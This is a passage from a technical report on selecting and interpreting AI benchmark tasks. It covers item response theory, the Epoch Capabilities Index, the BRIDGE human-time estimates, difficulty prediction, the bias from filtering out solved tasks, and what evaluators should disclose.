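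Adaptive selection also avoided most questions with wrong answer keys. Random sets of 100 questions from the MMLU benchmark contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, while adaptively selected sets of 100 contained 0.01. Strong models do no better than weak ones on a question with a wrong key, so its discrimination parameter *a* is low and the method rarely selects it.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety benchmarks. The rule measures a model's overall safety efficiently, but it may never select the one dangerous request that the model would grant.

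Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a richer method called PSN-IRT, in which a neural network estimates four numbers for each question: difficulty, sharpness, guessing rate and feasibility. The guessing rate is a very weak model's chance of success, and feasibility is the highest chance a very strong model can reach. A low feasibility suggests a badly written question. They applied the method to the answers of 12 language models to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks.

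The researchers then picked the 1,000 most informative questions and compared the resulting ranking of strong models with one based on people's preferences. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.90, compared with 0.24 when they used all the questions. These values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, in which the selected questions would agree with people on 20 of 21 pairs and the full set on 13. When the researchers included weaker models, τ rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. The result supports choosing informative questions, but seven models are too few to show how large the benefit is, and 12 answers per question are little evidence for estimating four numbers.

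The same study found that sharpness alone is a poor basis for choosing questions. The 1,000 sharpest questions separated strong models from weak ones so cleanly that all the strong models got nearly the same score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR and Naam both used in comparing rates of progress, applies IRT to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its formula is

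expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ turns log-odds into a probability, as in METR's formula. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Most models have attempted only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps are enough to put them all on one scale. Models that never took the same test can then be compared, including models released years apart.

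Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes are weak evidence of its ability.

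The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a value means nothing by itself, that values can shift when new results come in, and that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks. The index also reduces each model to one number, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

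Because the index has no natural unit, Ho and colleagues related it to METR's time horizons. A linear fit from capability to the logarithm of the horizon had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. When the index launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the converted horizon is uncertain even for a well-measured model such as GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that model runs from 158.95 to 164.88, so the horizon at the top of the interval is about 2.3 times the one at the bottom. This range doesn't include any error in the conversion, which Naam had to extend to much stronger models. Uncertainty in the index is still far too small to explain Naam's 33-fold gap by itself.

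The index is good for ranking models and tracking their progress. It does not estimate how much work they can do, because Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, rather than sampling them from a defined population of work.

### Estimating human time from models' results

BRIDGE, a method Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, uses models' results to estimate how long tasks take people, which avoids the expense of timing people on every task. It fits IRT difficulties to models' successes and failures on several benchmarks at once. It then uses METR's timed tasks to fit a line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, and predicts the time for every other task from that line. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time.

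The predicted times rose in the right order across the time bands of SWE-bench Verified and matched the bands better than guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On the Cybench problems that at least one model had solved, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the first-solve time. The method also tolerates missing data. When Liu and colleagues discarded 70% of their results, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. They estimate that time horizons double about every six months, which is close to METR's estimate.

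But BRIDGE assumes the relationship that this kind of label is often supposed to test, so it will predict a long time for a task that is quick for people and hard for models. At the invented firm, a context ticket is 3.6 Rasch units harder for Model A than a checkable ticket of the same size. If those units were the same as BRIDGE's, the method would predict that the context ticket takes people 19 times as long. Its predictions are useful for filling in missing times where human time is already known to track model difficulty, but they can't be used to find where the two diverge.

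They are also likely to be poor for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that model difficulty hardly changes.

### Predicting model difficulty before any run

BRIDGE avoids timing people but still needs models to attempt each task. Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict how difficult tasks are for models without any attempts, using tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a description of each task, its environment and the available actions, and had it write down its reasoning about the task. They then ran five small language models on this text and recorded each model's uncertainty about each next word. They combined these uncertainties with the length and structure of the description, a numerical summary of the reasoning, and information about the benchmark.

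| What the prediction uses | Rank correlation, tasks from familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty of one small model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Everything | 0.40 | 0.23 |

These correlations are within benchmarks, so they don't reflect differences in difficulty between benchmarks. On unseen benchmarks, a similar version of the method ordered about 60% of task pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak for choosing a new suite, but Krsteski and Meyer think the method could help rank candidates for a suite that models have already attempted. They estimate that it uses 25 times fewer tokens than running ten agents on every task.

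They also show that a popular accuracy measure can make a predictor look good even if it can't tell easy tasks from hard ones. It is the chance that a random successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a random failed one. A method that gave every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. Evaluators choosing tasks should therefore check how well a method orders tasks within one benchmark.

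A wrong difficulty prediction can also help find broken or leaked tasks. Krsteski and Meyer checked two tickets from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The one with missing information was harder than predicted, and the one with a leaked solution was easier. Two tickets are too few to show how often this works.

In an appendix, the researchers compared model difficulty with human time on the 1,676 tasks that had both, and found a rank correlation of about 0.42. Liu and colleagues' R² of 0.81 on METR's tasks corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.90. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, and some of the human times in the larger collection are probably rough. Even so, the lower figure suggests that the close relationship on METR's suite is not typical of agent tasks in general.

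### Difficulty may change with the next model

One problem with choosing tasks by model difficulty is that the estimates come from models that will soon be out of date. A task that models have an even chance of solving today gives less than half as much information once models improve by two Rasch units, and less than a fifth after three. Tasks that no model has solved are another problem, because IRT gives them all about the same maximum difficulty and so can't order them for a model strong enough to solve some. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting regularly. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

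The order of the tasks can change too, as it did in hacking contests once agents could use the right tools. But Kordi and colleagues' difficulty ranking of exam questions held for two newer models. Rankings probably last longer when new models improve at what the old ones could do than when they gain a new ability, such as using tools. An evaluator can check whether a ranking still holds by running every new model on the same random sample of tasks.

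### Filtering out the tasks that models solve

Benchmark designers often discard the tasks that current models can solve, so that the benchmark stays hard for longer. This makes the models look worse than they are. Suppose the invented firm's evaluator runs Model A once on every ticket and keeps only the tickets the model fails. Context tickets would then make up 89% of the test, up from 50%. Although Model A can do 55% of the firm's work, it would score 28% on a second run if repeated attempts were independent, and zero if they always had the same outcome.

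The filter also biases the comparison against the model used for filtering. Model B would score 44% on the same tickets if its failures were independent of Model A's within each kind of ticket. It would then appear to lead Model A by at least 16 points, when its real lead is 5.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering generally lowers every model's scores, and lowers them more when the filtering model is stronger. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that collecting examples that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Filtering can still be reasonable for a test meant only to detect new abilities, but the score then can't be read as a share of work.

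### Human time is easier to understand

Most people understand an hour of work more easily than an index value of 160 or an ability of 2.5. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the Epoch Capabilities Index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside unit, but is harder to interpret for the same reason. Ho and colleagues suggest describing gains relative to familiar models, for example as half the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though this helps only people who have used both.

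An evaluator can choose tasks by one label and report results by another. Strata can be based on whatever predicts success, and the report can still give success rates by human time within each stratum. For the invented firm, that would mean a table with rows for checkable and context tickets and columns for ticket lengths. A manager with no knowledge of statistics could quickly see from the table that length makes no difference to the success rate.

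### What to disclose

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, notes that when benchmark designers build tasks from real requests, the coverage depends on the source of the data and on how they filter it. Readers can't recover this information from a score. A report of results should include:

- **The population.** What work the tasks are supposed to represent, where they came from, and what share of candidates the evaluator rejected and why.
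- **The strata.** Each stratum's share of the population and of the suite, with the number of tasks and the success rate in each, so that others can reweight the results for their own work. Strata without any tasks belong in the list.
- **The human labels.** Whose time or judgment they reflect, how many are measurements and how many are estimates, and how the evaluator treated failed attempts.
- **The models behind the selection.** Which models the evaluator used to filter tasks or estimate difficulty, and when. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused. Its designers name the models and compare scores from those families with scores from three models that played no part in the filtering.
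- **Tasks at the extremes.** How many tasks every model solved, how many none solved, and whether anyone checked that the unsolved ones are possible.
- **The runs.** The number of attempts per task, the limits on time and tokens, the help available to the agent, and how a program or person judged success.
- **The uncertainty.** Whether the error bars allow for the choice of tasks and for similarities within task families, or only for variation between repeated runs.
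- **Results for each task.** With these, other researchers can try different strata, remove tasks that turn out to be broken, and refit the difficulties when new models arrive. If publishing the tasks would leak them into training data, the evaluator can publish the outcomes and labels under anonymous task numbers.
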